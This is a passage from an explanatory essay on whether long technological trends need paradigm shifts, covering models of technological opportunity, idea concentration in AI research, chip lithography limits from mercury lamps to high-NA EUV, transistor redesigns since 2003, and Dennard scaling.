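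New opportunity comes from outside. People sometimes make discoveries by accident, and these start as isolated points with no practical use. A radical innovation connects such a discovery to existing knowledge and so creates new space to fill. Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, write the bookkeeping as two equations:

change in knowledge = C
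change in opportunity = R − C

Here C is the flow of incremental innovations and R the flow of radical ones. Incremental innovations raise performance and use up an equal amount of opportunity. Radical innovations don't directly affect performance, but they make later improvements possible. Over any long period, incremental progress cannot exceed the opportunity available at the start plus what radical innovations add.

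A simple example shows how returns fall as researchers use up a technology's opportunities for improvement. Suppose a technology starts with 100 units of opportunity, and a fixed group of researchers turns a tenth of what is left into improvements each year. They gain 10 units in the first year, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. After 22 years, less than a tenth of the opportunity remains, and they gain about one unit a year. If a radical innovation then adds 100 units, their yearly gain jumps to about 11. A group that worked twice as fast, using up a fifth of what is left each year, would have about a tenth of the original 100 units left after ten years. The example reproduces the flattening of an S-curve but not its slow start.

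In *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* (2001), Olsson argues that researchers don't renew the opportunity earlier because the drastic innovation this requires is costly and risky. It pays only when incremental work has nearly exhausted the existing opportunity and driven profits towards zero. Paradigm shifts should therefore come when growth is poor, and he reports some empirical support for this pattern.

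Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, also derives that a larger research workforce has an ambiguous effect on growth in the short run but brings more frequent paradigm shifts in the long run. If that is right, adding a great many researchers would shorten both the life of each paradigm and the wait for the next one, which counts against premise 5.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In Olsson's model, researchers all do incremental work or all do radical work, and they switch together once the returns favour it. Growiec and Schumacher trace this to his assumption that doubling the researchers on a task doubles their output. They assume diminishing returns instead, so both kinds of work continue side by side, though growth can still come in cycles. Their model also doesn't guarantee a successor technology. If radical innovations are too scarce compared with incremental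 ones, technological opportunities dwindle and growth eventually stops.

Olsson also takes the accidental discoveries as given. More researchers can connect them to existing knowledge sooner, but the model does not explain why there should be enough of them. Nobody can observe technological opportunity directly, either. If slower progress is the only sign that it has been exhausted, the model cannot be used to predict slowdowns, only to explain them afterward.

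### Crowding into one approach

In both accounts so far, the difficulty of further progress depends on which ideas remain. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that it also depends on where researchers look. If the next breakthrough must combine ideas that the current one has not absorbed, a field that converges on the current breakthrough may lose the ideas it needs for a successor, even as its workforce grows.

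They tested this on 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract, then measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread across keywords using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and reached 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

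They also report that 54% of the 919,000 changes of subfield by individual researchers ended in AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they assign each researcher to the subfield in which that person published most in a given year. Someone who alternates between AI and computer systems therefore adds as many moves into AI as out of it. A share just over half implies only a modest net flow into AI.

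To measure exhaustion, Lu and colleagues treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten the next. It is new the first time it becomes stable, and dead once it has not been stable for three years in a row. The number of active ideas is the number that have ever been stable, minus the dead ones.

The number of active ideas surged along an S-curve after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer. Both times it later dropped below the curve's ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. During the current expansion of large language models, the curve also seemed to bend downwards before reaching a new ceiling.

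Nouns are a rough stand-in for ideas. "Transformer", "attention" and "diffusion" were all ordinary technical words before AI researchers gave them new meanings, so this method can miss a major new idea but count the name of a new product. When researchers rename an idea, the old noun can fall out of use while the work continues. Lu and colleagues got the same patterns with different software and with whole noun phrases, which helps with ideas that take several words to name. These checks don't help if vocabulary has changed for other reasons, for instance because many authors now write abstracts with the help of language models. However, the bar of ten papers stays fixed while the number of papers grows, so it should get easier for a noun to stay active over time, which makes a decline harder to dismiss.

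The evidence that each cycle exhausts itself faster is weaker than the evidence for the cycles themselves. The fitted curve has six adjustable parameters: a baseline, a height, a growth rate, a midpoint, and the start and speed of the decline. The AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has at most six yearly observations, too few to test whether the curve has the right shape. The keyword measure didn't change after AlexNet, so narrowing attention can't explain the decline in that cycle. The comparison rests on one breakthrough that was followed by narrowing and one that wasn't.

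The evidence after 2022 is even thinner, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Their data come from December 2025, and a noun must also pass the test in the following year, so 2024 is the last year they can classify. Any 2025 papers missing from the database would make ideas look less stable than they were, which could produce a false downturn at the end of the series.

They found similar cycles in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins. The number of new ideas rose and fell as cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, matured during the 2010s. It rose again from late 2018 with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Cryo-electron microscopy came out of academic work on instruments, so corporate money alone doesn't explain the cycle. AlphaFold produced a smaller burst of new ideas than microscopy had, but it also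 revived old ones that had nearly gone dormant. A breakthrough can evidently increase the number of active ideas as well as reduce it.

Concentration may also be efficient, since a field that has found a productive method has good reason to use it. Kuhn expected scientists to converge on a successful framework. During 2026, after these data end, AI systems improved at long software tasks faster than before, with no sign that a shrinking vocabulary was slowing progress. Lu and colleagues can reply that they are concerned about the variety left for a successor, and that a paradigm can keep improving quickly while its alternatives disappear.

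## Physical limits: chip lithography from mercury lamps to extreme ultraviolet

A short formula gives the finest pattern a chip-printing machine can make with a given kind of light. Chip lithography is therefore one of the few technologies whose limits engineers can calculate in advance, as chemists could for naphthalene. But chipmakers have rarely changed technology exactly at the calculated limit. They moved to new light sources while the old ones could still improve, and later spent years printing patterns finer than the limit seemed to allow, at rising cost.

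### How a scanner prints a pattern

Manufacturers build a chip in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with *resist*, a light-sensitive film, and put it into a *scanner*. *Lithography principles*, by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners, explains that a scanner is essentially a projector. It sends light through a *mask* that carries the pattern, and its optics focus a reduced image onto the resist. The scanner repeats the exposure across the wafer until it is full of copies. With the usual kind of resist, a chemical developer then washes away the exposed parts, and the remaining resist protects the material underneath while the manufacturer etches the pattern.

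ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines, it is

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The *half-pitch* is half the distance from one line to the next, which equals the width of a line if lines and gaps are equally wide. The *numerical aperture*, or NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. It is the sine of half the cone's angle, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between the last lens and the wafer. The index of air is about 1, so no lens in air can have an NA above 1. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the angle of the lighting and the resist, and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

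That floor comes from diffraction. A mask with regular lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines spread them further apart. The lens has to collect at least two beams, because one alone lights the wafer evenly and prints nothing. If the light hits the mask straight on, the first side beams leave at equal angles on either side of the central one, and the lens can collect them only if k₁ is at least 0.5. If the light comes in at a slant, the central beam can pass through one edge of the lens and a side beam through the opposite edge, so the two can be twice as far apart and the minimum k₁ halves to 0.25.

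Engineers can thus print finer lines in three ways. *Optical lithography* (Ronse, 2006) describes the order in which the industry prefers them. The first choice is to lower k₁, because this can be done on existing scanners. Besides slanted light, the methods include masks that shift the light from alternate openings by half a wavelength, so that the light cancels out between neighbouring lines. The second choice is a larger aperture, which requires a new scanner and reduces the depth over which the image stays in focus. The last is a shorter wavelength, which usually requires a new light source, new lens materials and a new resist, and takes 5 to 10 years to mature.

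The formula's forecasts are only as good as the numbers put into it. *Marching of the microlithography horses* quotes a 1975 judgement that diffraction generally limited optical methods to lines wider than 5 micrometres, or 5,000 nanometres (nm). The judgement was probably based on a mask held just above the wafer, with no lens in between. Diffraction still limits today's scanners, but they print lines almost 400 times finer than that.

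### From mercury lamps to lasers

The first machines to project a reduced image in steps across the wafer appeared in the 1980s. They used the g-line of a mercury lamp, blue light with a wavelength of 436 nm, and printed lines about 800 nm wide, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shorter wavelengths of exposing sources*. In the early 1990s, manufacturers moved to the i-line, ultraviolet light of 365 nm from the same type of lamp, which required new lens glass that let ultraviolet through. Line widths fell below 500 nm, and then to 350 nm with larger apertures and better resists. The i-line's wavelength was only 16% shorter than the g-line's, so most of the improvement came from the other two terms in the formula.

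The next step, to 248 nm, was much harder. Mercury lamps gave too little light at that wavelength, so manufacturers replaced them with krypton fluoride lasers. As ASML's *Light and lasers* explains, krypton and fluorine do not normally combine, but with enough energy they form short-lived molecules that give off ultraviolet light. At first, even these lasers were about ten times weaker than the i-line lamps. The old resist also absorbed too much light at 248 nm.

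Chemists solved both problems with a more transparent resist in which light releases an acid. When the manufacturer bakes the wafer, each proton from the acid triggers thousands of reactions without being used up, so the resist needs little light. But tiny amounts of ammonia in the air neutralised the acid and left an insoluble skin on the resist. According to Ronse, researchers took a few years to understand this and related faults, and factories then had to install charcoal filters. The chip-design software company Cadence dates the switch to krypton fluoride to 1989, while the museum puts its practical use in the late 1990s. The gap fits Ronse's estimate of how long a new wavelength takes to come into use.

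Krypton fluoride scanners then went from printing 250 nm lines to about 100 nm lines at the same wavelength. Increasing the aperture from 0.65 to just over 0.8 improved resolution by about a quarter, and the rest of the gain came from halving k₁. The i-line also kept improving after its successor arrived, eventually reaching 220 nm, finer than the first krypton fluoride machines could print. Factories still use it for coarser layers because it is cheaper to run.

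Argon fluoride lasers, with a wavelength of 193 nm, followed in 2001. The switch again required changes to the laser, the lenses and the resist. The industry expected to move on to 157 nm within a few years, but chipmakers never adopted it. Most common optical materials block light at that wavelength, as Laser Focus World's *Lasers light the way to ever-shrinking chips* reported at the time.

### Water between the lens and the wafer

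With no shorter wavelength available, engineers increased the aperture. In 2003, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the company developed a scanner with a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for this light, so the aperture could exceed 1 and reached 1.35. Light of 193 nm shortens to about 134 nm in water, so immersion improved resolution more than the abandoned laser would have in air. Chipmakers needed new scanners with larger lenses, but they could keep the argon fluoride laser.

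At the lowest possible k₁, the formula gives

0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm.

In practice, immersion scanners reached 38 nm, which means a k₁ of about 0.27. That left almost no room to lower k₁ further. An aperture above 1.35 would have required lenses and liquids with a higher refractive index, which were not available, as *Analysis of Lithography Based Approaches In development of Semi Conductors* (2015) notes. Extreme ultraviolet light, the intended successor, wasn't ready either, so all three ways of improving a single exposure had stalled.

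### Printing one layer several times

The formula limits how closely a single exposure can space its lines, but a layer can be exposed more than once. In *multiple patterning*, chipmakers divide a dense pattern among several masks. To make lines 18 nm wide with 18 nm gaps, half the limit for a single immersion exposure, they first print every second line, spaced 72 nm apart center to center, and narrow the lines during processing. Then they print the lines in between. Each exposure stays within the 36 nm limit, but the finished layer has a half-pitch of 18 nm. Four exposures could in principle reach 9 nm.

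Each extra pattern needs another mask, another pass through the scanner and more etching. The patterns also have to line up. A traditional rule of thumb allows a misalignment of about a third of the smallest feature, or 6 nm in this example. When neighbouring lines come from different exposures, any misalignment makes one gap wider and the next narrower.

If every exposure costs the same, a layer with twice as many lines costs twice as much to print with double patterning, so the printing cost per line no longer falls. A shorter wavelength prints the denser layer in one pass. Chips can still get cheaper with multiple patterning, because the other costs of processing a wafer are spread over more transistors and not every layer needs the finest lines, but the saving is smaller. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* reports that the price per transistor fell more slowly after the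 introduction of double patterning and of a new transistor shape, the FinFET. Because the two came at about the same time, the slowdown can't be attributed to lithography alone.

Multiple patterning kept the 193 nm wavelength in use for much longer than planned. Chipmakers had expected extreme ultraviolet at the 45 nm generation, then at 28 nm, then at 16 or 14 nm. These names label manufacturing generations and no longer measure any particular part. Each time extreme ultraviolet was late, chipmakers paid for more exposures. The limit was therefore partly economic, because denser chips were still physically possible with the old light, but each increase in density cost more than before. This trouble might be visible in a chart of costs but would barely show in a chart of transistors per chip.

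### Extreme ultraviolet

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Chipmakers began using it in volume production in 2019, 33 years after a Japanese researcher first presented images made with it. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so it has to travel in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses and masks that reflect light. Each mirror has over 100 thin layers and still absorbs about a third of the light that hits it. If each surface reflects 65%, only 1.3% of the light remains after ten reflections (0.65¹⁰).

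The source therefore has to be very powerful. In ASML's design, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin 25 micrometres across. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) describes how engineers struggled to reach 250 watts, the power needed to print 125 wafers an hour. A dimmer source could have printed the same lines, but too slowly to be affordable.

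The resist posed another problem, because an EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nm, so the same energy arrives in far fewer photons. The photons land at random, and when few hit a feature, some lines come out ragged or broken. Newer resists contain tin or hafnium, whose heavy atoms absorb EUV light better than carbon compounds do. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* still lists this randomness, alignment and cost among the central limits of EUV.

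The first EUV scanners for volume production had an aperture of only 0.33, compared with 1.35 for immersion. The wavelength was 14 times shorter, but the smaller aperture cancelled about three-quarters of that gain, leaving a 3.5-fold improvement at the same k₁. The table compares what the formula allows with what scanners achieve:

| Scanner | Wavelength | Aperture | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Achieved | Actual k₁ |
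|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton fluoride, early | 248 nm | 0.65 | 95 nm | 250 nm | 0.66 |
| Krypton fluoride, later | 248 nm | 0.8 | 78 nm | 100 nm | 0.32 |
| Argon fluoride in water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm | 0.33 |

Between the g-line and immersion, features shrank 21-fold, from 800 to 38 nm. Shorter wavelengths contributed a factor of 2.3, and better apertures and processes a factor of about 9. Incremental research therefore accounted for most of the reduction over those two decades, although it depended on occasional changes to a shorter wavelength. With EUV, the wavelength provided all of the gain, and engineers could then improve the poor aperture it started with. This resembles the start of a new S-curve, but Sood and Tellis's strict definition requires a different scientific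 principle. Every machine in the table belongs to the same platform under that definition, because scanners still project light through optics onto resist.

### High-NA EUV in 2026

High-NA EUV scanners keep the 13.5 nm light but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. At the lowest k₁, the limit falls from 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10.2 nm to 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.55 ≈ 6.1 nm. In *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*, Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova (2026) give the practical figures as 13 and 8 nm and list the drawbacks of the change. The depth of focus shrinks to about a third. The new mirrors also reduce the mask's image eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, so an exposure covers only half the former area. The largest chips no longer fit, so manufacturers have to print them in two halves and stitch the halves together.

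On 15 July 2026, ASML announced the first high-volume logic product made with high-NA EUV scanners (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Intel uses them to print certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors. It can also print those layers on ordinary EUV scanners, with the same share of working chips. This is good evidence that high-NA EUV works in a factory, but not that it saves money. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, points out that Intel designed this generation for ordinary EUV and is using it to gain experience with the new scanners before later generations need them.

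Cutress puts the price of a high-NA scanner at about $380 million, two to three times that of an ordinary EUV machine. He also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one high-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one, so it saves money only if it replaces at least three ordinary exposures. SemiAnalysis expected high-NA to become the cheaper choice for most layers around 2030. Multiple patterning, which once extended the life of the 193 nm laser, is now doing the same for the first generation of EUV.

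Other chipmakers have been more cautious than Intel. By September 2026, Intel had put a million wafers through high-NA scanners, including those used for tests and research, or about three-quarters of all the wafers ever exposed on them, according to Amir (2026) in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*. Samsung was moving more slowly in its contract chipmaking business, where the debate was more about financial returns than about the share of working chips, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus*. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had long played down the technology. As late as July, it had no plans to adopt it soon because of the expense, according to Lapedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.

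TSMC changed course on 8 September, when it and ASML (2026) announced that it would use high-NA scanners in volume production from 2030, matching SemiAnalysis's estimate. The two companies also want to replace the industry's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, which would make stitching unnecessary. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) puts the expected productivity gain at 40%. Larger masks would make the existing resolution cheaper to use without making the lines any finer. In 2022, ASML expected high-NA scanners to enter high-volume manufacturing in 2025. Intel's first product came about a year later than that, and TSMC's will come at least five years later.

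### Beyond 13.5 nanometres

Engineers could increase the aperture again, to 0.75, which at the present k₁ would bring the half-pitch just below 6 nm. Conventional designs would need more mirrors for this, and each added mirror would absorb some of the light. Another proposal is to shorten the wavelength to 11.2 nm, using light from a xenon plasma and mirrors of ruthenium and beryllium. At the same aperture and k₁, that would make lines 17% finer.

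Es'kin and colleagues propose a design for either wavelength with only two reflections between mask and wafer. Small flat mirrors would direct each diffracted beam separately, which would allow an aperture of up to 0.99 and keep 50–60% of the light in each beam. In their simulations, the design resolved a pair of 6 nm lines, but they tested focus errors only up to 5 nm, and nobody has built the system. A less radical proposal by Shintake, which they cite, uses four mirrors in total instead of ten. He estimates this would cut the electricity needed to generate the light from 1 megawatt to about 80 kilowatts, so using fewer mirrors could lower the cost of EUV even without improving its resolution.

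*Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) reports that 13.5 nm light has printed lines with a half-pitch of 5 nm in the laboratory. The experiment crossed beams of light to make regular stripes, a method that cannot print the varied patterns of a circuit. But it shows that a resist can record such fine detail, so the wavelength and the resist would still allow progress beyond today's scanners.

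Much shorter wavelengths would worsen the random variation in photon numbers. *Evaluation of X-ray/EUV Nanolithography Facility at AS Through Wavefront Propagation Simulations* (2023) lists this among the main difficulties, together with mask defects and less sensitive resists. Halving both the wavelength and the width of a square feature would double the energy of each photon and quarter the feature's area. The scanner would then have to deliver eight times as much energy per unit of area to hit the feature with the same number of photons. Without a much stronger source or a better resist, it would print far fewer wafers an hour.

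## What counts as a switch: transistors from planar to gate-all-around

Finer lithography is useful only if the smaller transistors still turn off properly. Partly for this reason, chipmakers changed the transistor's materials or shape four times between 2003 and 2022, and they plan a fifth change. The four changes so far count as four switches to a new technology or as none, depending on how a switch is defined.

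### How a gate controls a current

A *field-effect transistor* turns a current on and off with an electric field. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an account by Intel engineers, describes its parts. Current flows from one terminal, the *source*, to another, the *drain*, through a strip of silicon called the *channel*. A third terminal, the *gate*, sits on top of the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulation. In an n-type transistor, a positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel, which then conducts. In a p-type transistor, a positive voltage shuts the current off. Chips combine the two types in *complementary* logic, or CMOS, so a circuit draws power mainly while switching.

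The drain's voltage also creates an electric field that reaches into the channel. This hardly matters in a long channel, but in a short one the field extends almost to the source, and some current gets through even when the gate is off. The leak is worst deep in the silicon, where a gate on the surface has the least influence. Engineers call these problems *short-channel effects*.

Engineers can make shorter gates work by thinning the insulation, putting the gate on more sides of the channel, or thinning the channel so that no part of it is far from the gate. At the Belgian research centre imec, Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of channel thickness in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*. In the simulations, a silicon channel 4.5 nm thick worked with gates as short as about 12 nm, while a single layer of molybdenum disulphide, 0.7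 nm thick, worked down to about 4 nm.

### Four changes since 2003

Strained silicon, which Intel introduced with its 90 nm generation in 2003, made transistors faster without making them smaller. Intel's *Strained Transistors* explains that changing the spacing of the silicon atoms by about 1% lets charges move through the crystal more easily. Intel wrapped the n-type transistors in a film that stretched the channel, and built the source and drain of the p-type transistors from silicon-germanium, which squeezed the channel. Drive current, the current a transistor carries when on, rose by 10% in the n-type and 25% in the p-type. Intel estimated this added only about 2% to the cost of a wafer.

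By then the insulation under the gate was only 1.2 nm thick, or five atoms. At that thickness, electrons pass through by quantum tunnelling, and this leakage grew about a hundredfold in two years. Intel could not make the insulation any thinner, so it kept the same thickness for the next generation.

A thicker layer of a different material solved the problem. The gate's influence on the channel is proportional to k divided by the insulator's thickness, where k measures how strongly the insulator concentrates an electric field. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* puts the k of the likely replacement, a relative of hafnium oxide, at six to eight times that of silicon dioxide, so the layer can be six to eight times as thick and give the gate the same control.

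Finding a material that worked was harder. For two years, every candidate that Bohr and colleagues tried trapped electric charge, until they began depositing the material one atomic layer at a time. Paired with a silicon gate, the new insulator slowed the current in the channel, so they replaced the silicon gate with a metal one. Intel began volume production of this *high-k metal gate* in 2007, at the 45 nm generation. According to Intel figures reported by Semiconductor Today (2007), it increased drive current by over 20% and cut leakage between source and drain more than fivefold.

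Until then, the channel had always been *planar*, lying flat under the gate. In a *FinFET*, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers its sides and top. Intel introduced the design in 2011 with its 22 nm process. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Foundry 3nm Gate All Around Process Node, 3GAE, Delayed* identifies this as the industry's first move away from planar transistors. The fin has to be thin for the gate to control all of it. *A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor for Circuit Simulation* (2014) gives the rule that the fin's width should be at most half the gate's length.

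Fins eventually became a problem because shorter gates needed thinner fins, which also had to grow taller to carry enough current. A designer who wanted a stronger transistor could only add whole fins, as *Integration of 3-level MoS2 multi-bridge channel FET with 2D layered contact* (2022) points out. *Gate-all-around* transistors replace the fin with a stack of horizontal *nanosheets* and surround each sheet with the gate. Designers can vary the width of the sheets, as they could with planar transistors but not with fins. Samsung (2022) announced the first production of gate-all-around transistors in June of that year, at its 3 nm generation.

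### Gate-all-around chips in 2026

Samsung, TSMC and Intel all make gate-all-around chips in 2026. Their own figures for their first such processes are:

| Process | Older process | Performance | Power | Transistor density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung 3 nm | Samsung 5 nm | +23% | up to −45% | about 1.19× |
| TSMC N2 ("2 nm") | TSMC N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15× |
| Intel 18A | Intel 3 | +18% | −38% | 1.3× |

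The performance and power figures for TSMC and Intel are alternatives, so a customer can have either a faster chip at the same power or one that uses less power at the same speed. Samsung's density figure follows from its claim of 16% less area. Samsung has since begun mass production of 2 nm chips, according to Taiwan News.

TSMC started volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*). Apple introduced its first N2 chip, the M6, in a Mac mini on 25 August 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Apple gives 2nm debut to Mac, not iPhone*), and an iPhone chip followed in September. N2 brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter (TSMC, 2026) and 8% in the third (黃, 2026, *台積電財報*). It is not yet as profitable as older processes, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall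 in the company's gross margin to the growing share of N2 chips.

Intel launched its first 18A processors, the Panther Lake series, in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The density gain from 18A looks the largest, but part of it comes from moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Intel (2026) explains in a technology brief that this alone shrinks blocks of circuitry by 6–11%. Without the wiring change, the density gain would be roughly 1.16 to 1.22 times, close to what Samsung and TSMC report. TSMC plans similar wiring for its next process, A16, and expects up to 1.10 times the density from it.

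The names of these processes are labels that don't measure progress. If they were real dimensions, going from "3 nm" to "2 nm" would cut a circuit's area by more than half, but TSMC reports only 15% more transistors per unit of area. The names already didn't match gate length in 2002, when Intel announced that its 90 nm process would have gates 50 nm long. The name of the planned A2 node means 2 ångströms, or 0.2 nm, less than the width of a silicon atom, but in the design that Xi and colleagues studied for it, the gates are 10 nm long and repeat every 36 nm.

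### Stacking the two types of transistor

The n-type and p-type transistors in today's chips sit side by side. Wiring space and the gap between the two types now limit density more than transistor size does. A *complementary FET*, or CFET, puts one type on top of the other. Xi and colleagues note that this could double density without shrinking any horizontal feature.

Simulations suggest a smaller gain. In *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies*, Benkhelifa, Mayr and colleagues (2026) designed a small AI chip with ordinary nanosheets and then with stacked ones. The stacked version took up 24.7% less area. Only about half of that reduction came from stacking, which allowed circuit cells to be 3.5 wiring tracks tall instead of 4. The other half came from assuming that wires and gates would be slightly closer together in the later process.

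Stacking also has electrical drawbacks. The tall, narrow connections between the layers helped make each cell about 6% slower. At the same voltage, the whole stacked chip still ran 30% faster than the ordinary one because its wires were 12% shorter in total, but it used 75% more power. Benkhelifa and colleagues also report that at a lower voltage, the stacked chip matched the speed of the ordinary one with 68% less power. That figure overstates the benefit of stacking, because they ran the ordinary chip at 1 volt, and at 0.8 volts it was almost as fast and used less than half the power.

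No chipmaker has put CFETs into volume production. On Imec's roadmap, channels remain silicon until about the A2 node, and atomically thin materials come in, if at all, only after silicon CFETs reach their limit. Xi and colleagues doubt that these materials would help much even then. They found that the gates could not be placed any closer together than in silicon, because the electrical contacts would need as much room.

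### Four ways to count

Bohr and colleagues called the high-k metal gate the first big redesign of the CMOS transistor since the late 1960s, and Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, agreed. But all the transistors in this history, from the planar ones to the planned silicon CFETs, have a silicon channel, work by the field effect and form complementary logic. One observer can therefore count five switches, including the planned one, and another can count none. The count for changes already in production depends on the criterion:

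| Criterion for a switch | Number since 2003 | Changes that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| New physical principle | 0 | None |
| New architecture | 2 | FinFET, gate-all-around |
| Old skills made obsolete | 0 or 1 | Perhaps the high-k metal gate |
| Renewed rate of improvement | Depends on the metric | High-k metal gate, if the metric is leakage |

Dosi's definition of a paradigm includes a physical principle, and Sood and Tellis use the same test for a platform. If a switch requires a new physical principle, a single paradigm, based on the field effect, sustained Moore's law from 1971 to 2014. The claim that long trends need new paradigms would then be false for chips over that period. Its defenders can reply that the field effect has a limit. At room temperature, a conventional transistor needs at least 60 millivolts more on the gate for each tenfold rise in current as it turns on. A better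 gate can bring the transistor closer to that limit but not past it, so chips may eventually need a new principle.

**A new architecture.** FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors changed the shape of the channel and the position of the gate, whereas strained silicon and the high-k metal gate changed materials. If a switch requires a new architecture, the history supports the claim that trends need successors, and CFETs would be the third such successor. But a successor in this sense can closely resemble what it replaces. A nanosheet is much like a fin turned on its side, with the gate also covering the edge that used to be attached to the wafer, so going from three gated sides to four may be a refinement of the FinFET rather than a new approach.

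**Skills made obsolete.** Unlike vacuum tube engineers, transistor engineers kept most of their methods through each change and added to them. In *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors*, Mistry, Allen and colleagues describe an Intel process that combined the new high-k metal gate with strained silicon. Nearly twenty years later, TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) found a high-k metal gate around the nanosheets of a chip on sale. The high-k metal gate is the change most likely to count as a break in skills, because it replaced the silicon dioxide and silicon in the gate and required a deposition method new to chip production. But Intel, which had been a leader in the old method, developed the new one itself. By this criterion, the trend needed one switch at most.

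**A renewed rate of improvement** looks like the most relevant criterion, because the argument is about trends, but the answer depends on the metric. The high-k metal gate reversed a rapid rise in leakage through the gate insulation. The first gate-all-around processes, however, did not return density to its old pace of doubling about every two years, since N2 added only 15%. Fins might have done even worse, but no company built an equivalent fin process to compare. This criterion also risks being circular. If any change that keeps a trend going counts as a switch, then trends need switches by definition.

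The argument about deep learning must use the same criterion for a switch throughout. Under premise 2, long trends depend on successors, and under premise 5, incremental research, which keeps an approach's central principle, will not find the next ones. If that principle is the field effect, all four changes came from incremental research. If they were not switches, Moore's law continued without any, and premise 2 fails for transistors. If they were switches, incremental research found them, which is evidence against premise 5. Keeping both premises would require treating the transistor's shape as its central principle. The FinFET is the best case for this view, since researchers had built fin-shaped transistors in the laboratory more than a decade before chipmakers needed them.

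## A trend that ended: Dennard scaling and the turn to multicore processors

Transistor counts kept rising after 2004, but a chip's speed on a single program improved much more slowly. Until then, smaller transistors had also been faster and used less energy, so existing software sped up with each new processor. This depended on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, which chipmakers could not keep doing.

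### Dennard's rule

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. Engineers divide all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor, κ, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same.

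The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f,

where V is the supply voltage, f is the frequency of switching and C is the capacitance, the charge that the circuit stores per volt. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulation. The area falls by κ² and the thickness by κ, so C falls by κ. The time needed to switch is the charge, C × V, divided by the current. The charge falls by κ² and the current by κ, so the transistor switches κ times as fast, and f can rise by κ. Power per transistor therefore changes by a factor of

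(1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1/κ².

Since κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, power per area stays constant. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the typical κ as 1.4 per generation, so each generation offered twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, with no extra heat to remove.

If the voltage stays fixed, power per transistor changes by (1/κ) × 1 × κ = 1, so it doesn't fall at all. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat doubles. After three generations, a 50-watt chip would have become a 400-watt chip of the same size. Chipmakers can reduce the problem by holding the frequency down, but even then the heat grows:

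| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× | 0.7× |
| Power per area | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard and colleagues tested their rule by building transistors with κ = 5, which shortened the channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. When they plotted the small transistors' currents and voltages at a fifth of the scale, the curves closely matched those of the large ones. But the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off did not follow the rule, which they warned was a particular concern for memory chips.

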